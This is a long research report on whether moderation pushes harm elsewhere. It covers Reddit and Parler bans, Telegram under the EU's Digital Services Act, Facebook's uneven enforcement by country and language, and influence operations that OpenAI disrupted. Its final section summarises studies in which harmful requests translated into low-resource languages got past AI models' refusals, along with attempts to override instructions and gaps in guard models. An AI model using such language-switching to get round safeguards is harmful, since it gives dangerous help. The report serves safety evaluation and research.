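Studies of single bans cover fewer groups but measure the effects more directly. In 2015, Reddit closed several of its discussion forums, called subreddits, for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied two of them in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). One ridiculed fat people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and the other was racist and had over 20,000. The researchers compiled a list of hateful words typical of each forum, then compared how often its members and similar Reddit users used those words before and after the ban.

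After the ban, more accounts than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech. Many of these moved to other subreddits, where hate speech did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the problem did not spread within Reddit. The researchers could not see what happened outside Reddit, but according to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, they thought the ban "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful", because many of those who left had joined a network without moderation.

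Even on Reddit, people's behaviour may have changed by less than the 80 per cent fall suggests. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study included posts in the forums that Reddit closed. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone writes 100 slurs a month in such a forum and 25 elsewhere on Reddit. If the forum closes and the person then writes 20 a month elsewhere, their total falls by 84 per cent, but the number they write elsewhere falls by only 20 per cent.

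Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem when they studied a larger ban. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 hateful forums without suspending their users. After the ban, those users' comments elsewhere on Reddit contained about 20 per cent fewer slurs than expected from the trend among other users. The researchers also found a fall when they compared people within the same discussion, so the users had not merely moved to politer forums. The most active of these users also wrote 10 per cent more comments on the rest of Reddit. The researchers take this as a sign that few switched to other platforms, though someone can comment more on Reddit and also join another site.

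### Communities that built their own sites

Some banned communities leave together. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two of them from Reddit to websites that their leaders had set up. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blame women for their lack of a relationship, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The table is calculated from the study's counts of users and posts, including comments, in the 120 days before and after each measure.

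| Community | Count | Before, on Reddit | After, on its own site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | −52% |
| The_Donald | Posts | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | −10% |
| Incels | People who posted | 18,088 | 2,270 | −87% |
| Incels | Posts | 358,000 | 411,000 | +15% |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that posts fell much further, by 55 per cent for The_Donald and 73 per cent for Incels. They measured the sudden drop in daily posts at the time of the move, after allowing for the trend on each site. Posting on r/Incels had been rising quickly before the ban, so the community might have written far more if it had stayed. Posting on The_Donald's new site recovered later, with a sharp rise after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Some days are missing from the Reddit data, so the totals in the table may slightly understate activity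 before the move.

Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different things. The bans interrupted the communities' growth and removed about half or more of their members. Over the next four months, however, the remaining members wrote roughly as much as the whole community had before.

This was not because the bans had provoked them into posting more. The researchers matched 8,651 usernames across r/The_Donald and its successor, and 286 for Incels. These people had been far more active than average on Reddit, and they typically posted less after moving. For The_Donald, the typical user posted a little over half as much as before. The most active quarter cut their posting by about three-quarters, while the least active quarter doubled theirs. Some of that contrast would have appeared without a ban, since people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the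 next.

### How a community can become smaller and more extreme

A community can become more extreme on average without any member changing. In a hypothetical community, 80 casual members and 20 committed ones each write 100 posts. If 5 per cent of the casual members' posts and 20 per cent of the committed members' posts are toxic, the overall share is 8 per cent. If only the committed members move to a new site, the share there is 20 per cent, although the number of toxic posts has fallen from 800 to 400.

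That was only part of the explanation for The_Donald. Among users whom the researchers could match and who had at least one toxic post on each site, the share of posts that software rated as highly toxic rose by about 32 per cent, so the same people had become more hostile in their posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this happened because the users no longer had Reddit's moderation to restrain them. Some may have held the same views all along but kept their worst posts off Reddit. Among Incels users the increase was 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

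If toxicity rose by 32 per cent across The_Donald's whole site, the change in the number of toxic posts depends on how one counts posts. A 10 per cent fall in posts would mean about 19 per cent more toxic ones than before, while a 55 per cent fall would mean about 41 per cent fewer. The ban clearly reduced the number of participants and newcomers, but it is uncertain whether it reduced the amount of toxic writing.

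Moving to a permissive site doesn't always make people more hostile. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, a right-wing alternative to Twitter, and compared those Twitter had banned with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay there. But according to the journal version, users with accounts on both networks were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents, and toxicity on Gettr did not rise substantially over time. Hostile users may do less harm, at least to people outside their group, when they have no opponents to attack.

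### Parler: when the alternative site goes offline

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users and was popular with conspiracy theorists and the American far right. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting Parler. It stayed offline until it found another host in late February.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used records from people who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their devices. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had mainly used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. They needed the comparison group because interest in all these sites was surging at the time.

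| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a displacement rate of roughly 150 per cent on computers and 90 per cent on phones. Both rates are imprecise, and some people visited several sites in a day. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant change when they counted all fringe sites together, including Parler. Visits are also a crude measure of harm, because watching a video on Rumble counts the same as organising violence on Telegram.

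Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think earlier studies made bans look more effective than they were. Researchers who follow only one platform, or one platform and its official successor, miss people who go elsewhere. If they count only posts, they also miss people who read without posting. This criticism applies to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' own earlier work on The_Donald and Incels, since some of the members who disappeared may have moved to Gab or Telegram.

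The kind of ban probably matters at least as much as the method. People who lose Reddit or Twitter lose an audience that no fringe site can match. Parler's users lost only one of several fringe sites with similar content and users, so they had little reason to give up, like the spammers who switched from Chinese domain names to Russian ones. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, a 2024 study of well-known individuals, fits this explanation. It found that bans reduced the attention they received across the internet, not just on the platform that had banned them.

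### Platforms below the size threshold

Mitts argues that regulation helps create these refuges because governments concentrate on the largest platforms, so extremists move to smaller ones that face less pressure. Her main example is Telegram's position under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms.

The DSA puts its strictest duties on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to society, including risks from coordinated manipulation that breaks no law. Smaller platforms mainly have to deal with reports of illegal content and protect children.

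Telegram had 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). It has since stopped publishing an exact number, and for February 2026 said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". Mezha (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that EU officials expected their own investigation to find more than 45 million, but Belgium's regulator, which supervises Telegram, told Euronews (2025) that it thought this unlikely. The European Commission's list of very large platforms, updated on 6 November 2026, does not include Telegram. WhatsApp joined the list in January 2026 and Reddit in August.

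Part of the dispute is about whom to count. The Commission designated WhatsApp because of its Channels feature, which broadcasts to the public, and did not count private messaging. People can read Telegram's public channels without subscribing. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, argue that the Commission's guidance would include these readers and that Telegram's figures may not. The guidance isn't binding, and by July 2026 the Commission had not used its power to set a binding method. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to count conservatively and some freedom to do so.

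Telegram appears to moderate much less than its closest counterpart, WhatsApp Channels. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón counted about 12,000 moderation decisions by Telegram in 180 days, compared with more than 194,000 by WhatsApp Channels. They acknowledge that a higher number could also mean that users report more or that the platform removes too much. They also found a pro-Kremlin propaganda network on Telegram.

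The threshold can't be what first attracted extremists to Telegram, though, because the Islamic State was using the app years before the Commission named the first very large platforms in April 2023. Platforms below the threshold aren't necessarily lenient, either. Reddit closed 2,000 hateful forums six years before it was designated in August 2026. The threshold lets Telegram keep a policy it had already chosen, so the difference in protection persists. The designations of WhatsApp and Reddit may let researchers test whether the stricter rules also cause displacement.

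The EU's separate rules on terrorist content apply to Telegram despite its smaller size. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global turnover, according to Belgium's regulator, BIPT. Euronews (2025) reported that BIPT received 454 notifications of cross-border orders under these rules in 2024, all about Telegram. The orders show that rules based on the type of content can reach a smaller platform. But the total isn't evidence that most terrorist content in the EU is on Telegram, because BIPT covers only companies under its jurisdiction.

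Applying every duty to every platform would close the gap, but small companies have fewer staff and less money to comply. Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI rules that cover only the largest models or developers.

### When platforms adopt similar rules

If extremist groups exploit differences between platforms, the obvious response is to reduce them. Mitts found that when several platforms adopted similarly strict rules, extremist organisations had more trouble keeping official accounts. They then spread more of their material through unofficial accounts, which are harder to trace to them.

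Small platforms can limit misuse by removing content or tightening their rules. In late 2022, users linked to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, began leaving Telegram for another messaging app, TamTam, to avoid having their content removed. TamTam deleted more than a dozen of their channels. Stabile suggests that close monitoring and public pressure may explain the deletions. Parler also tightened its rules, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity among its existing users fell, although some users may have taken their worst posts elsewhere.

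The main industry body for cooperation is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, so a small company can recognise a video that a large one has already identified. By 2025 it had nearly three dozen members, not including TamTam. Membership is voluntary, and the system depends on large companies continuing to contribute. Stabile warns that it could become less useful as some of them cut their safety staff.

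Mitts also warns that centralised moderation gives a few organisations too much power over speech. If one platform removes a lawful post by mistake, the person who wrote it can publish it on another, but if every platform uses the same database, they all remove it. Aligned rules are effective against extremists because users lack alternatives, but this also makes errors and political abuse more harmful. Governments can influence who is affected, because platforms rely heavily on official lists of terrorist organisations. In February 2025 the United States added several drug cartels to its list, and Stabile reports that senior officials had threatened to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists.

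Olaizola Rosenblat also warns that uniform rules might deepen the resentment of people who already distrust authority. Mitts finds that extremists use anger about bans to recruit. Her proposed remedies include shared open-source tools and more support for small platforms, which would help them enforce their own rules better without requiring every platform to prohibit the same speech.

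## Influence operations: weaker enforcement outside English and outside rich countries

Protection can also differ between users of the same platform. Internal Facebook documents and platforms' reports to EU regulators are good evidence that people outside the United States, and people who post in languages other than English, have often had less protection against influence operations and other harmful content. There is much less evidence that operators switched targets to take advantage of this. Most influence operations are meant to sway a particular country, so an operator who finds Americans hard to reach usually gains little by deceiving Hondurans instead.

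### How Facebook ranked countries

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to US authorities, and a group of news organisations obtained copies. According to an internal summary from 2020, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), 16 per cent of the company's effort against misinformation went to countries outside the United States. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a similar figure from The Atlantic, 13 per cent of staff hours on misinformation.

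Almost three-quarters of Facebook's daily users lived outside the United States, Canada and Europe, according to The Logic. Americans therefore got well over ten times as much of this effort per user as users outside those regions. The gap may have been unusually wide in 2020 because of the American presidential election. But the United States and Canada also supplied nearly half of Facebook's revenue, which gave the company a commercial reason to protect users there first.

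Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook divided up its protection for elections at the end of 2019.

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" to monitor the network continuously, and alerts to local election officials |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
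| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | Everywhere else | Staff looked at election material only if moderators passed it on |

In its defence, Facebook said it had to set priorities. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed UN principles, under which a business considers the scale and severity of a harm and whether it can provide an effective remedy. Native speakers moderated content in more than 70 languages. Once Facebook made a country a priority, it typically needed a year to improve enforcement there and build classifiers, the software that detects hate speech. One internal note proposed building classifiers first for countries with continuing violence and using quicker measures elsewhere.

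It was reasonable for Facebook to rank countries by risk, because dividing its staff equally between them would have left fewer people where a false rumour could start a massacre. But the company didn't act on its own ranking. In 2020 it considered Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan among the countries most at risk, yet it had no misinformation classifiers for any of them. India was in the top tier, but staff who studied a Hindu nationalist group there wrote that Facebook never flagged much of the group's content because it lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. In January 2021, months before the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

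Another explanation for these gaps is profit. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, an academic article focused on Africa, argues that platforms neglect markets they expect to earn little from. Both explanations could be true, since a company can rank countries by risk and still spend too little on the poorer ones.

### Honduras and Azerbaijan

*Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) summarises a 7,800-word memo that Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist, posted to colleagues on her last day at the company in 2020. The memo set out evidence that the governments of Honduras and Azerbaijan, among others, had used fake accounts to influence the public.

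In Honduras, President Juan Orlando Hernández received likes from fake Facebook profiles that had names, photographs and job titles. By August 2018, he was receiving 90 per cent of the fake engagement with political figures that Facebook knew of in the country, according to Whistleblower Network News. One person ran both the president's official page and hundreds of the fake profiles.

In August 2019 Zhang warned managers about a campaign by Azerbaijan's ruling party to harass opposition politicians and independent news outlets. Facebook took 14 months to announce that it was removing the network, which had more than 8,000 accounts and pages. Less than six months later the campaign was back on Facebook, according to a Guardian investigation reported in Taipei Times (2021).

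The Guardian (2021) examined Facebook's internal records of more than 30 cases of political manipulation in 25 countries. Facebook acted quickly when a case affected the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or Poland, and slowly or not at all in places such as Afghanistan. Most people in Taiwan, South Korea and Poland don't speak English as a first language, so language alone doesn't explain the difference. The Guardian concluded that Facebook prioritized wealthy countries and cases likely to attract press attention.

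These cases show poor protection but not displacement. Hernández wanted to look popular in Honduras, so better enforcement in Poland could not have diverted him there from another country. Weak enforcement may still have induced some of the misuse, because a government has more reason to create fake accounts if it expects them to last a year rather than a few days.

Zhang (2021), in *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement*, wrote that accounts used for fake likes and followers were rare in the West and common in the Global South. This also compares places at one time, and the difference could be due to enforcement, but also to how many people in each place were willing to sell or lend their accounts.

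### Labels and removals by language

The campaign group Avaaz tested whether Facebook acted on claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had already debunked. It examined 104 posts (Avaaz, 2020) and another 135 (Avaaz, *Left Behind*, 2021).

| Language | No warning label, April 2020 | Neither labelled nor removed, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 26% (US fact-checks only) |
| French | 14% (1 of 7) | 58% |
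| Italian | 68% (13 of 19) | 69% |
| Portuguese | 50% (7 of 14) | 50% |
| Spanish | 70% (7 of 10) | 33% |
| Arabic | 22% (2 of 9) | Not included |
| All except English | 51% | 56% |

The overall gap appeared in both years, which makes it more credible, but the figures for single languages are much less reliable. Enforcement was better in French than in English in 2020 and far worse a year later, while enforcement in Spanish improved sharply. Avaaz suggests that press attention during the American election helped Spanish speakers, but the first sample had only ten posts, so chance could explain much of the change. The investigators also chose the posts themselves, so the percentages may not apply to misinformation on Facebook as a whole.

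By contrast, a much larger study of Twitter found no link between a hateful tweet's language and its chance of removal. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on 21 September 2022. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets are rare, so the study could have missed a modest difference between languages, but Twitter seems to have protected speakers of all eight badly.

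Tonneau and colleagues then simulated what Twitter's reported moderators could have achieved if software had ranked the tweets and they had reviewed the most suspicious first. The moderators would have prevented a meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The number of moderators in a language therefore indicates how much protection a platform could provide, which may be more than users actually get.

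The simulation also partly supports the platforms' argument about cost. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure would have cost at most about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue for English alone, and 7.9 per cent for all eight languages. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results, because it had more posts and the software performed worse on it.

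### Moderators in Europe since 2023

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each EU language, which has made staffing easier to compare. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study of reports from 2023 and 2024, estimated that about 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language. The figure was about 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat.

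The study also compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on X had only 7 to 9 per cent as many moderators per post as English. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian had 78 times as much content. YouTube was more even, and most EU languages there had more moderators relative to their content than English did.

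X has reported that 1,117 of the 1,275 people on its worldwide moderation team had English as their main working language. It counted 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish and one for Italian, though some others could help in a second language. X says it hires for the languages most common in the reports moderators review. This could perpetuate a gap if people stop reporting posts in a language because nobody acts on their reports.

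Small languages don't always have far fewer reviewers per person than large ones. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, lists 470 reviewers for German, six for Estonian, four for Latvian and one for Maltese, in figures that appear to cover Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. That is about five reviewers per million people in Germany and Austria, four per million in Estonia and two per million in Latvia. But these ratios don't show whether a team is large enough to work around the clock, and four people who each work 40 hours a week are too few to keep even one of them on duty at all times.

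Euronews reported that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. Its total number of moderators for the EU then fell from 6,354 to 5,807, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025).

Reports from the second half of 2025 onward follow a common EU template, but they are still hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with the data from all eight of the largest social media platforms. For instance, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Dividing the number of moderators by that figure would make Dutch speakers look far worse protected than they are.

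Meta has also reduced some protection in the United States, the country it used to favour. In early 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme there and loosened its rules on derogatory language, Tech Policy Press reports. European fact-checkers feared wider cuts, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). A publication from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025. Some of that fall could be due to fewer mistaken removals, because Meta says it began correcting over-enforcement in late 2024.

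The American change may offer a test of whether operators move to where enforcement is weaker. If they do, more of them should have turned to American audiences after January 2025 than to audiences in countries that kept fact-checking.

### Operations aimed at Argentina and Africa

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two influence operations that targeted regions where platforms have often spent less on enforcement. OpenAI found the operations because the people running them used ChatGPT, and it banned their accounts.

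The first, which OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its operators worked from several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. They ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Other accounts posted comments to make it look as if ordinary people supported Rudnev. The Argentine edition of Rolling Stone had written about him, and some of these accounts attacked it in comments under its posts about music.

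The second, "No Bell", probably came from Russia. One ChatGPT user wrote posts and long articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The posts appeared on Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Many of the articles appeared on real African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly an academic with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists.

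OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's material spreads, not how many people it persuades. In Category 1 the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category 2 it spreads to either more platforms or more communities, and in Category 3 it spreads to both. In Category 4 it reaches mainstream media, in Category 5 celebrities amplify it, and in Category 6 it leads to a policy response or calls for violence.

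The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Operation | Intended audience | Reach on social media | Mainstream media | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; most posts drew fewer than ten reactions | Regional news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Sub-Saharan Africa | One page with about 3,000 followers; three with almost none | African news sites | Low 4 |
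| Fish Food (linked to the Russian network Rybar) | Several countries | Main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers; one post on X with over 150,000 views | None found | High 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs (from China) | United States and others | Little or no engagement | None found | 1 |

An operation can reach Category 4 with one article on a small regional news site, however few people read it, so Trolling Stone outranks Fish Food despite a far smaller following. The comparison also covers only four operations, run by different people for different purposes, so it doesn't show that it is easier to deceive Argentines or Africans than Americans.

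The two operations also failed on Facebook, where weak enforcement should have helped them. In the African case, Meta took down the pages, and its tip prompted OpenAI's investigation. Both operations had the most success getting articles published on news websites. If a weak safeguard helped them, it was probably editors' vetting of contributors.

### Did politics or enforcement decide the target?

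Weaker enforcement isn't needed to explain the choice of Argentina, because Rudnev was arrested there. The operators of No Bell could have picked other countries, but much of their material suited the ones they chose. They wrote about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya and about a German arms maker's subsidiary in South Africa. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said it was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

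Operations against well-defended audiences are further evidence that politics matters more than weak enforcement in the choice of target. In a second Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report, the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so they used VPNs, which hide a user's location. One of their work reports discussed backup accounts and ways to stop Facebook noticing that accounts were coordinated. They responded to enforcement by changing their methods while keeping the same audience. A less protected country was of almost no use to them, however easy it was to reach.

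Contractors may be more mobile, because they can sell campaigns in many countries. A Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to help with commercial proposals for covert campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi, Cameroon and Madagascar. The most ambitious plan had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. If fake accounts last longer in some countries, a contractor can offer campaigns there more cheaply, and clients may buy campaigns they would otherwise have gone without, which would be induced misuse. However, OpenAI didn't find activity on the ground that matched these plans, and nothing in them indicates that enforcement influenced the choice of countries.

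No Bell offers one hint of movement between countries. OpenAI found references to earlier pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia that had already been taken down. The operators may have turned to Kenya or Ghana after losing those pages, but they may equally have run all the pages at once. Even if they moved, they stayed on Facebook and in the same part of the world, so there is no reason to think they had found a less protected audience.

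### After a takedown

A network that loses its accounts can also target the same audience on another platform. Influence operations probably have more to lose by moving than the extremist groups that went to Telegram, because an operation that wants to change public opinion has to reach people who don't already agree with it.

That gives operators a reason to rebuild on the same platform, as Azerbaijan's ruling party did on Facebook. Replacement accounts can be easy to get. One of No Bell's pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier instead of building its audience themselves.

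Some networks use smaller sites. A Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister in late 2025 posted on Blogspot and the art site Pixiv as well as X, and OpenAI notes that Meta had reported similar activity in 2023. But operators often use many platforms from the start, so their presence on a small one doesn't show that a takedown drove them there. Platforms hold much of the information that could settle this, such as when a network opened its accounts, but publish only part of it. Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, which covers the networks it removes, became half-yearly in 2026, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

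## AI models: weaker safeguards in less common languages

AI models have often been easier to misuse in languages that appear rarely in their training data. In 2023, translating a harmful request into one of these languages was often enough to get an answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Later tests have found smaller and less consistent differences between languages, though they mostly covered models that are now old. Published misuse cases don't show offenders choosing a language for its weak safeguards. The evidence is better that the gaps harm ordinary speakers of these languages, who can get a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

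### Why safeguards weaken outside English

Developers train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it English, and then use mostly English examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. What the model learns can be less reliable in other languages, especially low-resource ones, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum reports that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and then only in a handful of major ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are especially concentrated in English.

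A model may understand a request in Hausa without connecting it to the refusals it learned in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal signals of models given harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the signal that accompanies a refusal was less than 10 per cent as strong as in English. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the prompts adequately, so the weak point was probably the link from meaning to refusal. However, a weak signal doesn't prove that a model would have given a harmful answer.

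More safety training may not be enough to fix this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that several attribute the problem to the first stage of training. If that stage includes little text in a language, later safety training is less effective in that language. Local developers who then train the model on more text in the language can weaken its existing safeguards, even if all their examples are harmless.

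Developers often translate English examples to cover other languages, but translation can change what makes a request harmful. In one joint test by government institutes, reviewers judged Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some supposedly malicious requests no longer made sense as tests in that context. English examples also omit local dangers, such as a toxic product sold only in one region.

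Careful translation can still help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 translated examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, translating messages into English before checking them for toxicity worked better for most low-resource languages than using a multilingual filter.

### What has changed since 2023

A 2023 experiment with GPT-4 made the subject widely known. Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages had a success rate of 79 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent in English and less than 15 per cent in other high-resource languages.

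Translation alone now seems much less effective. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Six gave harmful answers to at most 10 per cent of the translated requests in each language. In 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with requests from the same collection, and it gave harmful answers to 83 per cent of those in Kiswahili.

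Every model Marx and Dunaiski tested still gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance. With fewer than 50 requests, they could easily have missed a modest gap. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also well behind the leading ones when the study appeared.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore, in ten languages ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human reviewers found, on average, 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's.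 Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English.

The amount of text available in a language did not fully explain the gap. Attempts to override instructions succeeded most often in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. An offender who speaks Kiswahili might therefore gain more by switching models than by switching languages.

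*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One model handled about 46 per cent of the tasks safely and the other about 23 per cent. Both rates were far lower than in the earlier test, although the models and tasks were different. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only on one of the two models, and no language was consistently weakest.

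### Guard models

A developer can also add a guard model, a separate AI model that screens messages for harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three guard models and two simpler filters in eleven languages. The tests used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to criticise it.

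The test measured how well each system ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In nine of the languages, the average score was 0.65 for a small guard model and 0.81 for two larger ones. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger models scored only 0.54 to 0.59, barely better than the small one. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the statements were clear enough to people who knew the language.

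The table gives the errors of the two larger guard models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both guard models flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi but also missed the most hate in it, so counting only wrongly flagged statements would make Hindi speakers seem the best served. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements than in any other language, and it also missed more hate than in any language except Hindi. Making it stricter would catch more hate but also flag more harmless statements. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so developers can't assume that it protects a language well just because it was trained on that language.

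These results may not predict how guard models perform in normal use. The models' developers built them to screen requests to AI models, not to find hate speech, and the statements were written as test cases. None of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the gaps could be wider in languages that are. Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, so they have an interest in the weaknesses of existing filters, though they did not test any Tuteliq product.

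A small test can easily exaggerate the gap between languages. If a filter has the same 10 per cent error rate in ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 cases in each, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance. A similar calculation for the agent test, which had 156 tasks in each language, suggests that chance would produce gaps of roughly 10 to 12 points. The measured gaps were 21 points for one model and 24 for the other, so some of the difference is probably real, although errors in translating the tasks and tools could explain part of it.

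### When a garbled answer counts as safe

A model that barely knows a language may respond to a harmful request with nonsense. If researchers count only harmful answers, the nonsense improves the model's safety score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

| Response | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 60 |
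| Harmful answer | 10 | 10 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 30 |

In both languages, 10 per cent of the model's answers are harmful. But only 70 of its 100 answers in the low-resource language are intelligible, so about 14 per cent of the intelligible answers are harmful. If the model later learns the language better and its safeguards don't improve, some of the unintelligible answers may become usable harmful ones.

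Marx and Dunaiski found that some languages with fewer harmful answers also had more nonsensical answers, so the lower figures may not reflect stronger safeguards. In the first joint test, a model asked in Telugu about someone's parents gave an incoherent account of a film star. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" category for answers that reviewers couldn't sensibly judge.

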